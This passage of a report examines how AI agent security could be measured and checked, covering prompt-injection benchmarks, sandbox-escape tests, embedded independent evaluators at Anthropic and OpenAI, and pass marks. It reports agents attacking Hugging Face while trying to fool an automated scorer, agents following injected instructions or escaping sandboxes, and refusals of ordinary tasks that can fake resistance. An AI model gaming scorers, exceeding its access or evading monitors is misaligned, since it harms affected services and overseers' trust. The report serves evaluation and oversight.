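The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* argues that comparing prompt injection to scams shifts responsibility to users, because people can learn to recognise a scam but only the developer can fix a flaw in a model. It also argues that using agents for banking or confidential documents is hard to justify until there is a fundamental fix. That seems too strict as a general rule, because an agent that can read a bank statement but not make a payment or contact anyone carries much less risk than one that can do all three. The rule is more reasonable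 for agents with broad access and no fixed limits.

Even if the most hopeful view is right and very capable models resist manipulation better than people do, the many agents that run on smaller, cheaper models would still need containment. Those models followed injected instructions most often in the tests by Khodayari and colleagues, and companies that run many agents have the most reason to choose them.

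## What would measurable progress look like?

A buyer needs to know whether the next version of an agent is safer than the last one and safer than a competitor's. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that there was no rigorous, standardised way to compare agents' resistance to prompt injection. Companies tested their own systems with their own methods, and nobody independently verified the results. By December, a benchmark built with help from several developers had filled part of this gap. Outside assessors had also agreed to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, though mostly on other questions.

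### Proposals for shared measures

Anthropic wants standards bodies such as NIST to maintain shared benchmarks with industry groups and to encourage more third-party testing. It asks for benchmarks of injection resistance and of how reliably agents admit uncertainty. Attack success rates don't measure overstepping. The uncertainty benchmark would help with that, because an agent that notices it may lack permission can stop and ask. Anthropic's models did best in the most recent comparison between companies, so the company has something to gain from shared benchmarks, but its complaint about unverified results also applies to its own figures.

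The Frontier Model Forum published a list of open questions in June. It notes that many agent-security problems lack standard benchmarks or adversarial testing methods. It calls for automated attackers that can cover the full range of ways an agent can fail, and for benchmarks of how reliably agents handle sensitive tasks when nobody is attacking them. It also asks whether agents should lose each permission as soon as a task ends, which would be safer but awkward for a recurring job such as updating a calendar every day. The Forum presents all of these as research topics and doesn't propose specific metrics.

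In a March reply to NIST, Mallah recommends that evaluators copy the full production set-up, with every tool connected, and try injections through each source of data the agent will read. They should also test what the agent does when two people give it contradictory instructions, when it is close to the limits of its authority, and when part of the system has failed. Mallah considers results invalid unless the evaluators have controlled for cheating, such as a model searching for the answers. Cheating is a practical concern, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for a way to fool an automated scorer.

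Mallah was answering NIST's January request for information. CAISI had already published advice in 2025 on testing agents with new attacks. CAISI works with developers only with their consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary.

The UK's AISI has contributed mostly tools, including its testing framework, its sandboxing toolkit and SandboxEscapeBench. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but doesn't give a figure for that level. It also requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks for measuring accuracy and robustness.

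### What exists so far

Gray Swan's latest benchmark, which tests every model against the same attacks, comes closest to what Anthropic asked for. But it covers only prompt injection, and its attacks don't adapt to the model under test. The published comparison also comes from Anthropic, one of the companies being compared.

For sandboxing, the strongest models already score close to the maximum on SandboxEscapeBench. For verification, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist gives test designers a shared list of faults to look for, but it assesses benchmarks, not agents. τ-bench measures whether an agent passes a task every time, which covers part of what the Forum wants from a reliability benchmark, but only for customer service.

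### Real improvement and its imitations

The table compares what developers and researchers report now with what would be better evidence of progress. Entries marked "inferred" follow from known weaknesses in the tests, and the rest come from published proposals or results.

| Safeguard | What is reported now | What would show real improvement | What could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection resistance | Attack success rates after anything from 1 to 200 attempts, mostly from developers' own tests | A lower rate on a shared benchmark that a standards body maintains; a lower rate against an equally strong or stronger adaptive attacker, with no loss of utility (inferred) | Attacks the model has already seen in training; many copies of one attack; an agent that fails or refuses ordinary tasks |
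| Sandboxing | The share of deliberately weakened containers that a model escapes; developers' own incident reports | Tests in a copy of the production set-up; fewer escapes by the same capable agent, and a shorter time until the operator stops it (both inferred) | An agent too weak or unwilling to try; crashes that end the run early; incidents that nobody searched for (inferred) |
| Verification | The share of tasks that end in the correct state; the share of programs that pass a proof checker; reviewers' miss rates | Reliable results on sensitive tasks with no attacker present; tamper-evident logs of every step; fewer misses without more false alarms (inferred) | Tasks an agent can pass by doing nothing; proofs of trivial properties; an answer key that misreads the rule in the same way as the check (inferred) |

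The sandboxing row specifies the same capable agent because a change in the escape rate could otherwise come from the agent instead of the sandbox.

### What makes a figure credible

A figure means little without a description of the attacker and the number of attempts. Tracking progress also requires testing the old and new models against the same attacker. Otherwise a stronger attacker can make a newer model look worse, as probably happened with Anthropic's coding results between February and July. A developer that improves its attacker should retest its older models against it, as Anthropic did when it tested Opus 4.8 alongside Opus 5.

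The test cases should be private, because developers can train on public ones, even by accident. But outsiders can't easily check a result from cases they haven't seen. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, said at a conference in October that reproducing a test may require access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), which many companies keep secret. A standards body could help with checking results from unseen cases by keeping the cases private and running every company's agent on them. This is probably the best argument for Anthropic's proposal, since publishing more benchmarks would not provide such testing.

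Developers should also report security and utility results from the same configuration. Otherwise, they could report attack success with strict safeguards and task completion with loose ones, and no customer could get both results. If the agent sometimes asks for permission, the report should include the number of approvals it needs.

Uncertainty matters most when the improvement is small. In computer-use tests, attackers breached 7 of 14 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 1 of 14 against Opus 5. If the two models were equally vulnerable and each scenario were an independent trial, a gap at least this large would appear about 3% of the time. So 14 scenarios are just about enough to detect a huge improvement, but smaller improvements require far more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the breach rate from 10% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 435 scenarios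 for each model. Anthropic's browser test, with 129 scenarios, is probably too small to detect such an improvement.

Developers should also test the complete product. Solaiman pointed out that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so an evaluator who tests only the models may rank them incorrectly. In StakeBench's security results, the effect of changing the model likewise depended heavily on the browser program around it. Results for the model alone are still useful because they show how much protection remains if the safeguards around it fail. But testing complete agents is expensive, and Solaiman said the methods are still developing.

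Finally, evaluators have to repeat the tests after each release, including updates to the harness or classifiers. Testing only at release can also be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. For example, a test of the finished model can't show whether the company's monitors cover everything its staff run. Apollo now works as an embedded evaluator, so the argument favours its own services, but the incident supports the argument.

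### Who does the checking?

Mallah argues that a company's assessment of its own agent is not enough, and that people with no commercial interest in the agent should identify its risks. OpenAI also sees outside assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation". In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun to receive this access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to redact sensitive information in predefined categories, and it decides which passages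 fall into those categories.

Redaction can leave readers without important evidence, as it did in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), which examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Under similar terms, readers of a report on agent security might learn that a sandbox was inadequate without seeing the results behind that judgement. That would still be a useful warning, but nobody could use it to compare two companies.

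Others doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic announced the detailed terms a month later. Anthropic's lack of a veto makes it harder for the company to suppress a critical report, but it doesn't answer the objections about social ties or revocable authority.

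OpenAI's programme is broader but more restricted. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their assignments:

- Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
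- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, and has provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training.

The fourth, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, describes a review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

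These assignments could reveal a lot about why agents overstep, and the work on monitoring is a form of verification. But none of them focuses mainly on injection resistance or the strength of sandboxes. Even if all four succeed, a buyer probably won't be able to use the results to compare OpenAI's agents with anyone else's.

Apollo Research has some valuable publication rights as an assessor at OpenAI. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that its six-person team will work inside OpenAI for four months, plans two reports, and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses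 to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Transluce has a shorter, unpaid pilot of six weeks, starting in early December. It controls the text of its report, subject to OpenAI's redactions, and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused. But it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because an internal research model ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Transluce could report a problem in such a model to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted findings, but not to the public.

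Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and other researchers have made the same complaint about the whole programme. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to its employees. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but doesn't think they fulfil the September promise.

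Some standards for the evaluators' work are beginning to appear. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them and report publicly on them. Apollo designed this for models that deceive their developers, but it could presumably work for agent security too. For example, OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have triggered an alert before the Hugging Face breach is specific enough for an outsider to check. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

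### Is there a pass mark?

Anthropic, the Frontier Model Forum and Mallah propose tests and procedures for agent security without specifying what result would be good enough. Developers set some numerical targets for themselves, such as OpenAI's 30-minute target for alerting staff, but that target covers the response to a failure, and OpenAI is free to change it.

Different agents would need different pass marks. Mallah proposes that testing depend on how autonomous the agent is, what it has authority to do, how much harm it could cause and where it runs. A research assistant that can only read a company's documents would need much lighter testing than a group of agents that can make payments.

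An invented example gives a sense of how far apart two pass marks could be. Suppose a shopping agent and a banking agent each handle a million tasks a year, and one task in 10,000 contains an attack, so each agent faces 100 attacks. A successful attack costs $50 on average at the shop, where customers can return goods, and $20,000 at the bank. Each operator will accept expected losses of $500 a year. The highest acceptable attack success rate is then:

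acceptable loss ÷ (number of attacks × loss per success)

For the shop this is $500 ÷ (100 × $50), or 10%. For the bank it is $500 ÷ (100 × $20,000), or 0.025%, which is 400 times stricter. By the rule of three, the shop could show that it meets its target with no breaches in 30 independent scenarios, while the bank would need no breaches in 12,000.

The bank can make its task easier by limiting what an attack can cost. If software outside the model caps each loss at $500, the acceptable rate rises to 1%, and 300 scenarios without a breach would be enough. This suggests that a sensible pass mark for a bank would consist largely of fixed requirements that an inspector can check directly. Besides permissions that expire, Mallah proposes two such requirements: having a person authorise irreversible actions, and letting the monitoring system shut an agent down without waiting for someone to respond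 to an alert.

The example understates the bank's risk in one respect, because criminals would attack a bank's agent more often than a shop's. It may also understate the shop's risk, because records of complaints and returns would miss any attack the customer didn't notice. Even the lenient 10% threshold would have excluded all four shopping agents in StakeBench.

Governments could get suppliers to meet a pass mark without a new law. Mallah suggests that the US government set minimum security requirements for the agents it buys, which many suppliers would have to meet. But Mallah warns that guidelines take so long to write and adopt that they may describe an earlier generation of systems by the time they take effect. A mark based on a fixed set of attacks would go out of date especially quickly, as AgentDojo's scores show. Requiring a test against a current adaptive attacker would keep the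 mark relevant for longer, but regulators would have to decide regularly which attacker is good enough.
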